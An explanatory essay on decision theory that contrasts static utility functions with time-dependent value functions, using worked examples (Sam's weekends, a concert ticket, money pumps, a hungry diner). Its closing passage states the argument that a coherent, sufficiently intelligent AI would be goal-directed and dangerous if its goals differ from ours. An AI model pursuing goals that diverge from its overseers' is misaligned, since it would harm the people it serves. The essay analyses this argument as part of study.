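# Value functions over time and static utility functions: how to represent what an agent wants as a means

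## What are utility functions, value functions and policies?

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit its beliefs and wants. An agent is anything that chooses, usually a person. The theory's main tool is the utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

Some wants are harder to represent with a utility function than others. Suppose a person buys a train ticket to visit a friend. The day after the train leaves, the ticket is worth nothing to them, though they want to see the friend as much as ever. No single number for "having a ticket" is right both before and after the train leaves. Perhaps the ticket should not have a number of its own, or perhaps its number should depend on the date. The choice matters because a well-known argument concludes that every rational agent must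 act as if it maximised expected utility, and how much that conclusion rules out depends on what the numbers are assigned to.

### Preferences and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Decision theory starts with an agent's comparisons between options and derives numbers from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) writes A ⪯ B when the agent finds B at least as desirable as A. If A ⪯ B holds and B ⪯ A does not, the agent strictly prefers B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent. When the preference relation covers every pair in a finite set of options and is transitive (if A ⪯ B and B ⪯ C, then A ⪯ C), one can rank the options from worst to best and number them in that order.

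Numbers that represent only the order of an agent's preferences are not enough to rank gambles. Suppose two options have the numbers 2 and 4, and two others have 0 and 5. A coin flip between the first two averages 3, and a coin flip between the other two averages 2.5, so the first flip ranks higher. Replacing the 5 with a 10 keeps the four options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second flip then ranks higher.

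We can use lotteries to measure how far apart outcomes are in utility. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. Someone might prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can offer this person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until they no longer mind which they get. If that happens at three in four, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75; if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4. We can choose the zero and the unit freely, but the person's preferences fix the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities.

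The expected utility of a lottery L is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability:

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences this formula can describe. They need to meet four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
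- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, putting B in A's place inside a lottery, with the rest unchanged, never makes the lottery worse.

By the theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The agent need not calculate anything. Not everyone accepts the axioms. Many people violate independence when choosing between certain pairs of gambles, without seeming foolish, and some philosophers doubt that rationality requires comparing every pair of options. A later theorem by Leonard Savage doesn't take probabilities as given, and derives both the agent's beliefs and its utilities from its preferences.

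The theorem leaves open what an outcome is, which matters for the ticket. Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), takes a final outcome to be a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. By that standard, "having a ticket" is not an outcome, because it leaves out whether the visit takes place. Other writers take outcomes to be momentary states of the world or whole courses of events, and they disagree about which is right.

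The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expected utility theory appears to require both that an agent's preferences be consistent and that the agent prefer the options that serve its ends. The theorems seem to merge these requirements, but there are many ways to be consistent, and perhaps not all of them involve preferring what serves one's ends. For example, someone who consistently prefers expired tickets to valid ones violates no axiom, even if they sincerely say they want to visit a friend.

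### Rewards, values and policies

A holiday lottery involves one choice. To represent what an agent wants over many choices, computer scientists use a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward, which is a number attached to each step. How the agent reached its current state doesn't affect what happens next.

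*Decision Processes*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives a small example in which Sam is either healthy or sick each weekend, and either parties or relaxes.

| State | Action | Reward now | Chance of being healthy next weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Relax | 7 | 0.95 |
| Healthy | Party | 10 | 0.7 |
| Sick | Relax | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sick | Party | 2 | 0.1 |

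A history is the full sequence of states and actions: healthy, party, sick, relax, healthy, party, and so on. Its score is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted so that each weekend counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. With a discount factor of 0.8, the three weekends above score 10 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.64 × 10 = 16.4.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation. If Sam's action depends only on Sam's state, there are four possible policies: always party, always relax, party only when healthy, and party only when sick. A value function gives the expected total of future reward from a given state at a given time, if the agent follows a stated policy from then on. The same state can therefore have different values under different policies. If Sam always parties, being healthy is worth about 31.5 and being sick about 16.2. Under the best policy, which is to party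 when healthy and relax when sick, the values are 35.71 and 23.81.

The values under the best policy satisfy the Bellman equation. A state's value equals the reward now plus the discounted expected value of what comes next, for whichever action makes that sum largest:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + 0.8 × Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is a possible next state. When Sam is sick, the value of partying is 2 + 0.8 × (0.1 × 35.71 + 0.9 × 23.81), or 22.0. The value of relaxing is 0 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 35.71 + 0.5 × 23.81), or 23.81. So Sam should relax when sick, even though relaxing earns no immediate reward.

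That dull weekend has only instrumental value, which comes from what it leads to. Terminal value is the worth something has to the agent for its own sake, and rewards represent it in the MDP. A value function combines the two, since it counts both the current reward and the rewards expected later. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes a person who takes the car keys to drive to a supermarket for chocolate, then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the chocolate. The drive, the car and the keys lose their instrumental value, but the person likes chocolate exactly as much as before. Even before the earthquake, adding the worth of the keys and the drive to the worth of the chocolate would have been a mistake, because it counts the same chocolate several times.

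In everyday use, "utility function" covers both kinds of worth. The essay *Distinctions when discussing utility functions* contrasts a short "terminal" list, which gives, for example, 5 to a unit of one's own happiness and 3 to a unit of a relative's, with a "proximal" list, which gives 5 to gaining a dollar and −30 to an average headache. The proximal numbers are estimates of how much each item contributes to the items on the terminal list. A number for the ticket would belong on the proximal list and would need revising whenever the timetable changed.

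Sam's case also shows how values can change over time while the rewards stay the same. Suppose the number of weekends is limited. With one left, being healthy is worth 10 and being sick is worth 2, a gap of 8. With two left, the values are 16.08 and 4.8, and the gap grows to 11.28 because Sam's health this weekend also affects the next one. With none left, the gap is zero. The best action changes too. If Sam is sick with one weekend left, Sam should party, which is worth 2, rather than relax, which is worth 0. With two left, Sam should relax, which is worth 4.8, rather than party, which is worth 4.24. When there is a fixed last step, a policy that depends on both the time and the state can do better than any policy that depends on the state alone.

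### Two senses of "static"

Critics of static utility functions can use "static" to mean that the function's input is a momentary snapshot of the world, or that the function itself never changes. *Is strong coherence anti-natural*, an essay that questions whether humans and animals maximise "a single fixed utility function over states", combines both meanings in that phrase.

A utility function can be static in the sense that its inputs are momentary states, or in the sense that it stays the same over time, and it can have either property without the other. Suppose a traveller wants to have ridden every railway line in the country. A snapshot of the traveller stepping off the last train may not show whether the earlier rides took place, since tickets and diaries go missing, so the utility function has to take whole histories as inputs. It may still stay the same for life, in which case it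 is static in the second sense only. A child who ranks snapshots by the number of sweets in them, and ten years later ranks them by something else, has utilities that are static in the first sense only. A fully static utility function assigns each momentary state a number that doesn't depend on the time or on what came before.

*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Richard Ngo, 2019) stresses that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms constrain an agent's preferences at a single point in time. Neither the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem nor others in its family require an agent to keep the same utility function from one year to the next, or require that function to be defined over states rather than histories. Ngo has since lost confidence in the definitions of coherent behaviour he went on to develop, but these two points do not depend on them.

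A value function can look static when it isn't. If there is no last weekend, Sam's values of 35.71 and 23.81 stay the same from week to week and are assigned to momentary states, as in a static utility function. But they depend on the odds of falling ill. If a vaccine made parties safe, both values would rise even though Sam's rewards hadn't changed.

### The money pump

The usual reason given for why preferences should obey the axioms is that an agent that no utility function can represent will follow a dominated strategy, one sure to leave it worse off, by its own preferences, than another it could have followed. This is called a coherence argument. Its classic form, which goes back at least to Davidson and colleagues in 1955, is the money pump, a series of trades that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that together leave it with a sure loss.

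In Gustafsson's version, an academic faces three contracts. A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because the extra prestige costs only $500 in pay each time, but prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the prestige. The academic starts with A. The dean offers C for A and $20, then B for C and $20, then A for B and $20. The academic accepts each trade because it brings a preferred contract, but ends up with the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can begin again. No utility function fits these preferences, since it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

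This story only works against someone who doesn't look ahead. An academic who knows the whole sequence can see that taking B will lead to paying for A, and so stops at C. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The dean first offers to let the academic keep A for a small fee, with no further dealings. If the academic refuses, the dean offers B, and if the academic refuses that too, the dean offers C in place of A. An academic who looks ahead can reason backwards from the last offer. They would take C over A, so refusing B means ending up with C. They prefer B to C, so refusing the first deal means ending up with B. They prefer A minus a small fee to B, so they pay the fee, even though they could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

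This seems a good argument against cyclic preferences, but Gustafsson holds the agent's preferences constant from the first offer to the last, so it does not show that changing preferences from one day to the next is irrational. The ticket holder who pays on Monday and no longer cares on Wednesday does not necessarily have cyclic preferences.

Eli Tyre's *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments* raises a different doubt, about whether paying to end up where you started is always a loss. (A "Dutch book" is a set of deals that guarantees a loss.) Someone might eat a very good meal, feel full, and gladly pay to be hungry again so they can enjoy another. If the outcomes are "hungry" and "full", this person is a money pump, even though they think the fee is worth paying. Tyre grants that one could still recover a utility function by assigning the numbers to changes of state, so the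 example is a better objection to one choice of outcomes than to the ban on cycles.

### Three proposals

It hardly matters which description we use for Sam, because the rewards and probabilities determine the best value function, which determines the best policy except where two actions tie. However, the policy does not uniquely determine the rewards, since Sam would behave the same way if every reward were doubled. When nobody has written down an agent's rewards, theorists have to choose which description to start from.

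A defender of the fixed utility function assigns utility only to the visit. On this view, the ticket's value at any moment follows from the utility of the visit and the person's beliefs about whether the ticket will get them there, so it falls to zero when the train leaves.

In *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024), John Wentworth describes an agent that stores an instrumental value for each state at each time. These values measure how useful a state is for achieving a terminal utility that applies only at the end. The ticket then has a high value on Monday and a low one on Wednesday, and the Bellman equation specifies how the stored values must relate to each other.

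The remaining proposal is to describe and compare whole policies. The ticket holder's policy might be to buy a ticket if the train hasn't left and the friend is at home, and otherwise to keep the money. This policy doesn't assign the ticket a number. One commenter on Tyre's essay argues that a utility function over all of time can justify any behaviour, so it may be better to reason about policies directly. The commenter still considers utilities useful, because when people meet an unusual situation and have time to think, simple goals and beliefs probably predict their behaviour better than simple policies do.

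## Why does the worth of a means change while the end stays the same?

A means is worth having only to the extent that it improves the agent's chances of reaching an end. Those chances depend on the date, what else the agent could do, and what the agent knows, all of which can change while the end stays the same. Backward induction calculates the worth of a means at a given moment by starting at the last time step and working back to that moment.

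### Working back from the end

Suppose an agent cares only about which state it is in on the last day, T, and write u(s) for the utility of being in state s on that day. On day T there is no future to consider, so the value of a state is its utility: V_T(s) = u(s). On any earlier day t, the value of a state is the expected value of tomorrow's state, given the best action available today:

Vₜ(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₜ₊₁(s′)

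This is the Bellman equation from Sam's weekends, without the discounting and without any reward along the way.

A music fan wants to be at a concert on day 3. Being there is worth 10, and being anywhere else is worth 0. On day 2 the fan can hitchhike, which gets them there with probability 0.3, or take the train if they have a ticket, which gets them there with probability 0.9. Hitchhiking is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 and the train is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the fan's position on day 2 has a value of 9 with a ticket and 3 without one. The ticket is therefore worth 9 − 3 = 6 on day 1, and the fan should give up anything worth less than 6 to get it.

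Now suppose a friend offers the fan a lift that will reach the concert with probability 0.8. If the fan must choose one way of travelling in advance, the value of having no ticket is now 8, and the ticket adds only 1. If there is no lift and the train has already left, the fan has to hitchhike with or without the ticket, so the ticket adds nothing.

| Situation | Value with a ticket | Value without | Worth of the ticket |
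|---|---|---|---|
| Train still to leave, no lift | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Train still to leave, lift on offer | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Train gone, no lift | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The concert is worth 10 in every row. The ticket is as good at getting the fan to the concert in the second row as in the first, but it loses most of its worth because the fan's alternative has improved.

Time alone can also change values, as it did for Sam when few weekends were left. *Dynamic Programming* (Sargent and Stachurski, 2024) introduces backward induction with the economist John McCall's model of an unemployed worker. In each period the worker receives a wage offer and can either accept it and keep that wage for good, or live on unemployment pay and wait for another offer. Suppose unemployment pay is 10, offers are 20 or 40 with equal probability, and income in each period counts for 0.9 as much as income in the period before.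 In the last period the worker should take any offer above 10. With two periods left, refusing is worth 10 + 0.9 × 30 = 37 and accepting a wage w is worth 1.9w, so the worker should take anything above about 19.5. With three periods left, the threshold is about 22.6 by the same calculation. The worker should therefore refuse a wage of 20 with three periods left but accept it with two left, though neither the job nor the worker's tastes have changed.

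If there is no last period, the worker's values stay the same from one date to the next, as Sam's did, and with the numbers above the threshold stays at about 34.5. There is no final step to work back from, but one can guess the values and apply the Bellman equation to them repeatedly. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a proof that each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor. With Sam's discount factor of 0.8, twenty rounds remove about 99% of the initial error.

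### Writing the ticket into the utility function

Someone might calculate the 6 once and treat it as a permanent part of the fan's utility, which becomes 10 for being at the concert plus 6 for holding a ticket on day 3. If the fan keeps the ticket after the journey, they will then pay up to 12 for it in the first situation, 7 in the second and 6 in the third. They overpay by up to 6 in each situation because the calculation already includes the ticket's effect on their chances, and the extra 6 counts it again.

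Counting the ticket as worth 6 also distorts the fan's other choices. Suppose the conductor collects tickets on the train. Taking the train is then worth 9, and hitchhiking while keeping the ticket is worth 3 + 6, also 9. So the fan is indifferent between the two, although taking the train makes them three times as likely to hear the music. If a second ticket also counts for 6, the fan would rather stay at home with both tickets than be at the concert with none.

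Adding the worth of a means to the worth of its end counts the same value twice, like adding the worth of the car keys to the worth of the chocolate they help someone get. *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, traces this mistake to the fact that instrumental value, unlike terminal value, depends on an event's expected future. A designer who rewards a means by mistake can build this double-counting into an agent.

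An agent that doesn't plan and treats 6 as the most a ticket could be worth avoids the double-counting, but its valuation is still out of date. It will pay 5 for a ticket even when the friend has offered a lift, which leaves it with 9 − 5 = 4 in expectation when it could have had 8 without paying anything.

### The value of an action

The values so far have been those of states, but to choose, an agent needs to compare actions. Computer scientists use the Q-function for this. Qₜ(s, a) is the expected total of future utility or reward if the agent takes action a in state s at time t and follows a stated policy from then on. *Statistically Efficient Advantage Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning in Infinite Horizons* (2022) defines an action's advantage as its Q-value minus the value of the state.

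When the fan holds a ticket and there is no lift, the train has a Q of 9 and hitchhiking has a Q of 3. The state's value under the best policy is 9, so the train has an advantage of 0 and hitchhiking has an advantage of −6. No action has a positive advantage under the best policy, because the state's value already assumes the best choice. An action can have a positive advantage under a worse policy. If the fan always hitchhikes, for example, the state is worth only 3 and the train has an advantage of 6, so the fan should change policy. Policy iteration, a standard algorithm, improves a policy in this way. It calculates Q under the current policy, switches to the action with the highest Q in every state, and repeats.

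The ticket's worth is the difference between the Q of accepting it and the Q of refusing it. If someone offers the fan a free ticket on day 1, accepting has a Q of 9 and refusing has a Q of 3, so the ticket is worth 6.

### Why keep options open?

In the table above, the fan had to choose between the lift and the train without knowing whether the lift would succeed. Suppose instead that the friend will test the car on the morning of day 2, before the train leaves. With probability 0.8 it starts and the lift is certain to succeed. Otherwise there is no lift. A fan with a ticket can wait for the test, then take the lift if the car starts and the train if it doesn't, which is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8. Choosing in advance is worth 9 at most. Being able to put off the choice is therefore worth 0.8 to the fan, even though they care about nothing except the concert.

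The expected value of choosing after news arrives is never lower than the value of choosing before it, because the agent can ignore the news and do what it would have done anyway. The expected value is higher when some possible news would change the agent's choice.

Economists have studied this mostly for decisions that can't be undone. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, considers whether to alter an ecosystem now or preserve it and decide later, when more is known. Altering it now may be better than never altering it, but waiting may be better still. In the ticket example, suppose a stranger offers to buy the ticket for 2 before the car test and will offer the same afterwards. Without a ticket, the fan's prospects are worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6, so selling now gives 10.6. Never selling gives 9.8, so a fan who considers only these two options will sell at once. But a fan who waits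 can sell if the car starts, for a total of 12, and keep the ticket if it doesn't, for a total of 9. The expected value of waiting is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 9 = 11.4.

Traeger divides the gain from waiting into two parts. The simple option value is what being able to sell later would be worth even if the fan had to decide whether to sell without hearing about the car, which here is 10.6 − 9.8 = 0.8. The quasi-option value is what hearing about the car first adds, which is 11.4 − 10.6 = 0.8. Their sum, 1.6, exceeds the 0.8 that the fan gains by selling now instead of never, so the fan should wait.

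Uncertainty about one's later tastes can also make options worth having. *Closure operators* (2022) uses two people, Alice and Bob, to illustrate a model of this that the economist David Kreps proposed in 1979. Alice can predict perfectly what she will choose from a menu, so she cares only about the best item on it. Bob isn't sure which of two items he will later prefer, so he would like both to be on the menu.

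Since this reasoning isn't about any particular end, one might expect agents with very different ends to keep their options open. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers an imagined superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and finds that rationality does bias it towards choices that leave it more choices later. This means only that the agent is more likely to make these choices than if it picked among the available acts with equal probability. Having more options is also just a means, and its drawbacks sometimes outweigh its benefits. Gallow points out that choosing among more options takes more effort, and that having them can provoke resentment in people who have fewer.

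### The orthodox reply

None of these examples required the fan's utility function to change. Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) explains why by distinguishing the utility of an outcome from the expected utility of an action, which are different types of quantity even though both are numbers. It describes a simple decision system with a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility for each outcome, and a probability for each outcome given each action. In its example, someone's sister has pneumonia. Her survival has a utility of 1 and her death has a utility of 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't, so giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3.

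Yudkowsky uses the distinction against a philosopher who holds that people care only about their own states of mind. When reminded of a mother who dies pushing her son out of the way of a truck, the philosopher answers that she must have valued the feeling of importance she attached to that decision. Yudkowsky compares this to a type error in a computer program, because the philosopher started with a claim about which outcomes the mother wanted and switched to a claim about how she rated an action.

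Instrumental value disappears in this simple system because actions lead straight to outcomes. If the sister recovers and a black hole then swallows the Earth, both events belong to a single outcome. Instrumental value returns when we represent the events in between. If getting into the car usually leads to reaching the shop, however one gets in, planning first for getting into the car saves effort. But nobody who wants to drive to the shop would get into the car by tearing off its door with a steam shovel. Yudkowsky concludes that instrumental value is only an aid to efficient planning, and that an agent should drop it wherever the usual connection between means and end fails.

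This account gives defenders of fixed utility functions a strong reply to anyone who cites the ticket against them. If we substitute each day's Bellman equation into the one for the day before, we get

Vₜ(s) = the maximum, over all policies, of the expected value of u(final state), starting from s at time t

The right-hand side contains the fixed utilities, the agent's beliefs about what leads to what, and the policies open to it. Together, these determine V. For the fan, V₃ is the utility function, and V₂ and V₁ follow from it. If someone comes to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, the value of giving it drops sharply, while the utility of the sister's survival stays at 1. On this view, the value function is compatible with the utility function because it is derived from that function and the agent's beliefs.

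This reply seems right for the ticket, but it assumes that one can write the agent's end as a utility for final outcomes, and that the agent will choose tomorrow by the same values it uses in today's calculation. The second assumption can fail even if the agent's tastes are constant. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) note in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that an agent that plans up to a fixed final date will stick to its plan, but one that always looks the same number of steps ahead may not, because each new day adds a new final step to its calculation.

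A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay doubts that there are any terminal values from which to derive the rest. A chess program searches some moves ahead and then scores the positions it reaches. Those positions are "terminal" only because the program stops calculating there, and the commenter suggests that human terminal values are similar, since for us the game never ends. Another commenter answers that in Yudkowsky's sense only wins, losses and draws are terminal for a chess player. This answer works for chess, because a deeper search can show that the program scored a mid-game position wrongly, but no search could show that it was wrong to prefer winning. For people, it is often harder to tell which values further thought could correct.

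### Agents that cannot recompute everything

Real agents don't have time to work everything out afresh from their utilities and beliefs whenever they have to choose. With two possible actions a day for thirty days, there are more than a billion sequences of actions. Backward induction takes far less computation, because the agent calculates the value of each state on each day once and then reuses it. If there are 100 possible states, it needs 30 × 100 × 2 = 6,000 Q-values.

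An agent can't compute the exact value of every state when there are too many of them. Sargent and Stachurski imagine a bookseller who can stock between 0 and 10 copies of each of 100 books. There are 11¹⁰⁰ possible inventories, far more than the number of atoms in the known universe. The bookseller has to estimate roughly how good different kinds of inventory are, and these estimates form an approximate value function.

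Some agents never hold the beliefs that the orthodox reply uses to derive the values. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes model-based methods, which first estimate the probability of each next state and then plan, from model-free methods, which learn values or policies directly from experience. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a full table of transition probabilities has 10 million entries, while a table of Q-values has 10,000. The table of Q-values takes less memory, but model-based methods can often learn from less data.

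The two kinds of agent also respond differently to news. When the friend offers a lift, a model-based fan can add the lift to the model, recalculate, and lower the ticket's value from 6 to 1. A model-free fan has no model to update and may keep valuing the ticket at 6 until they learn from experience that it is worth less. People may use both methods. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay proposes that the brain calculates the total worth of something once, stores the result as a "quasi-terminal" value, and only occasionally recalculates it.

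So the orthodox reply specifies what an agent's stored values ought to equal, but it may not describe how the agent chooses. To predict what a model-free fan will pay for a ticket today, we need to know the value the fan has stored for it, even if that value is wrong. We can also check whether stored values are coherent with each other, as Wentworth proposes, without first knowing the utilities they are meant to serve.

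### Value passes from effects to causes

The orthodox reply puts no limits on the utility function itself, because it treats utilities as a record of an agent's tastes, which are not open to argument. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, argues that beliefs about causes should often constrain utilities too. For example, the worth of a headache pill normally depends on whether one has a headache, but someone who discovers that the pill has no effect should stop valuing it differently when they have a headache.

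Vassend makes this precise by adapting a principle about probability, the causal Markov condition. In a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, a variable's parents are its direct causes and its children are its direct effects. Under the causal Markov condition, once we know a variable's parents, learning about anything that isn't one of its effects doesn't change how probable it is. Vassend's condition for value reverses the arrows, so that value passes from effects to causes. Once we know a variable's children, learning about anything that isn't one of its direct or indirect causes doesn't change the value the variable adds.

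"The value the variable adds" has an exact meaning here. The value of x given y is the utility of both together minus the utility of y alone:

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y)

An action's advantage, Q − V, has the same form, with the action as x and the state as y.

Vassend's main example is a decision about whether to give a patient an antibiotic. The drug affects whether the patient's symptoms ease and whether there is an adverse reaction, and these affect the length of the hospital stay and the patient's welfare. A separate risk factor makes an adverse reaction more likely. Before treatment, the risk factor matters to the value of giving the drug. But if we take it as given that the symptoms ease and there is no reaction, the risk factor makes no further difference to the value of having given the drug, because it could only have mattered by causing a reaction. If researchers found that the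 supposed risk factor doesn't cause reactions, it should stop mattering to the value of the drug altogether.

This only works if the diagram includes every effect that two of its variables share, an assumption that Vassend calls value sufficiency. If we left out adverse reactions, the drug's value would still depend on the risk factor, but nothing in the diagram would explain why. Someone may judge the value of orange juice separately from that of their medication until they learn that the two together cause a nasty side effect, which they then need to add to the diagram. Nobody can be sure of having included every shared effect, so the assumption is always provisional, but Vassend argues that all decision-making relies on it.

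If the condition holds, total utility is a sum of one term per variable, each depending only on that variable and its children. The antibiotic example has eight variables with two possible values each, so a utility function without this structure would need 256 numbers, while Vassend's version needs at most 64.

A recursion like Bellman's follows when the diagram is a single chain of states and the value each state adds doesn't depend on the state after it. That added value is then a reward, and the utility of the chain from any state onwards is that state's reward plus the utility of the rest. This is only part of the Bellman equation used for the fan, since it contains no probabilities and no choice of the best action. Vassend notes that taking expectations can bring in probabilities, but doesn't work through the details.

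The split also shows which utilities to revise when beliefs about causes change. If a variable gains or loses a child, only its own term may need revising. Vassend gives 100 for high welfare, −10 for a long stay, 10 for relief from symptoms, −30 for an adverse reaction, and 5 for giving the antibiotic when it brings relief without a reaction. A treated patient who gets relief, has no reaction, leaves early and does well therefore scores 100 + 10 + 5 = 115. Now the doctors give a second drug that rules out adverse reactions. The antibiotic can no longer cause a reaction, so its term needs a new number. Vassend stipulates 2, which brings the total to 112, and keeps the other terms the same. The theory identifies the term to revise but not its new value, so in practice someone would have to ask the agent for it.

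Vassend's condition applies to the value something adds once its effects are given, not to its expected utility, so these terms are different from the changing worth of the fan's ticket. If we already know whether the fan reaches the concert, the ticket adds nothing, so its term is 0 before and after the friend's offer. The 6, the 1 and the 0 in the table all come from the probabilities. Vassend and the orthodox reply agree that, for a pure means, any change in its worth comes from a change in beliefs.

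Vassend's condition allows an agent to value the same state differently depending on how it came about, which many consequentialists would reject. A variable's children make only its non-causes irrelevant to its value, so its causes can still matter.

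## Should utility attach to momentary states or to whole histories?

The concert fan cared only about being in a certain place on day 3, which is a momentary state. Many wants also depend on the past. Someone who promised last year to repay a loan wants to repay it because of that promise, and the same payment would mean something else to them without it. So we need to decide whether to assign utilities to momentary states, to whole histories, or to something in between.

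### The hungry diner

Eli Tyre gives the example of a diner who pays to go from full back to hungry so as to enjoy another good meal. The example is part of Tyre's argument that utility functions may be a poor way to describe agents in general. We could still construct a utility function that fits the diner's behaviour, but Tyre sees little reason to do so if the money pump is no threat.

Suppose a diner pays 20 for dinner and then 5 to become hungry again, and the pleasure of eating dinner while hungry is worth 30 to them. If the only outcomes are "hungry" and "full", the diner ends up hungry again and 25 poorer. No utility function over hunger and money fits both payments unless the diner prefers having less money.

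We could instead assign the numbers to changes between states. If eating until full is worth 30 and becoming hungry again is worth 0, the diner gains 30 − 25 = 5 on each round trip. Or perhaps the diner wants only the enjoyment, as one commenter on Tyre's essay suggests. Hunger is then a means to it, like the fan's ticket. Being hungry is worth 30 − 20 = 10 while the restaurant is open, so 5 is a good price for it, but hunger is worth nothing once the kitchen closes.

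We can check whether the diner can be money-pumped by offering to make them full without a meal for a fee, and then hungry again for another fee. Someone with cyclic preferences between hungry and full would keep paying. Tyre's diner would refuse, because they would never get to eat. To find out whether the diner values eating when hungry for its own sake or only for the enjoyment, we could offer a pill for 3 that gives the same enjoyment. A diner who wants only the enjoyment should take the pill, but one who values the eating itself may not.

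Another commenter points out that the diner endorses the whole cycle, but not everyone who goes in circles does. Serial monogamists, for example, may feel that each step takes them towards something good, but would probably never endorse the whole sequence. The commenter prefers to treat "I prefer A to B" as a fact about how someone deliberates. Unlike the diner, a person with cyclic preferences over pizzas keeps changing their mind and wastes time thinking, even if nobody charges them for switching.

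Tyre anticipates the suggestion that utility should attach to changes instead of states, and replies that this only postpones the difficulty, since an agent might also want to rotate between different changes. For example, a diner might enjoy Thai food only after an Italian meal, and Italian food only after a Thai one. We could handle this by assigning numbers to pairs of dinners. But if the diner's tastes also depend on earlier meals, we need to assign numbers to longer and longer sequences of meals, and eventually the utility function takes whole histories as its inputs.

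### Why momentary states are not enough

One commenter on Tyre's essay describes a dilemma: if outcomes are states, modelling a sequence of decisions is "inherently a mess", but if they are histories, one can easily construct a utility function that any given behaviour maximises.

Attaching utility to momentary states can make an ordinary round trip look like a mistake. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a traveller who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home. The traveller isn't worried, because they wanted to go to Paris for a bit and then come home. But if only the final state counts, and the state includes only where the traveller is and how much money they have, they should never have gone, because the trip leaves them at home with less money.

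A static utility function can't make a three-day visit to Paris the best plan, even if it adds up a number for each day. If a day in Paris is worth more than a day at home, the traveller should stay in Paris and save the return fare. If it isn't, they should stay at home and save both fares.

We can fix this by putting more into the state. If it includes the number of days already spent in Paris, the first three days there can be worth 12 each and later ones 8, compared with 10 for a day at home. Then it makes sense to go for three days and come back, as long as the fares are low enough. The state could also include outstanding promises, or railway lines already ridden. But if we want to allow for anything an agent might care about, the state has to include everything that has happened so far, which makes it a history.

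### Why histories fit any behaviour

Take any policy π, however strange, that gives one action for each possible history so far. Assign a utility to each full history H as follows:

u(H) = 1 if every action in H is the one π gives at that point, and u(H) = 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π is certain to get a utility of 1, the highest of any history. The expected utility of any other policy is the probability that an agent following it never departs from π, which is less than 1 unless the two policies always lead to the same behaviour. So π maximises expected utility. Since π could have been any policy, every policy maximises expected utility for some utility function over histories.

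Giving one point for each step on which the agent does what π prescribes can fail if the agent can end the history early. Suppose a game lasts up to ten steps, and π ends it on step 3. Following π earns 3 points, but refusing to stop on step 3 and then obeying π for the other seven steps earns 9. The all-or-nothing version avoids this problem.

By the same construction, the academic who went round the dean's three contracts and lost $60 can be described as maximising expected utility, because that exact history might have been what they wanted. Their preferences could still be incoherent. If the academic compares contracts without caring about the order of the offers, and also wants more money, their preferences form a cycle and the $60 is a loss. But an observer who sees only the academic's choices can't prove that these are their preferences.

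Philosophers call this way of describing options fine individuation. A professorship offered at noon and the same professorship offered at one o'clock count as different options, so nobody faces the same pair twice. One suggested remedy is to ask people whether they were distinguishing the options this way. If the academic says the time of the offer made no difference, we can conclude their preferences are inconsistent.

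The constructed function is also useless as a summary. Ordinarily, a utility function over ten outcomes replaces 45 pairwise comparisons with ten numbers. But a function built from π has to contain all of π, so it is no shorter than a list of what the agent would do. Utility theory yields predictions only if we restrict the utility function, for instance by applying it only at the end, as Wentworth does, or by favouring simple functions.

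### Does coherence lead to goals?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, uses the construction to criticise an argument about advanced AI. According to that argument, a sufficiently intelligent system will maximise expected utility, because otherwise it would follow dominated strategies. It will therefore be goal-directed, meaning roughly that it will consistently do whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. If its goals differ from ours, we may be in danger.

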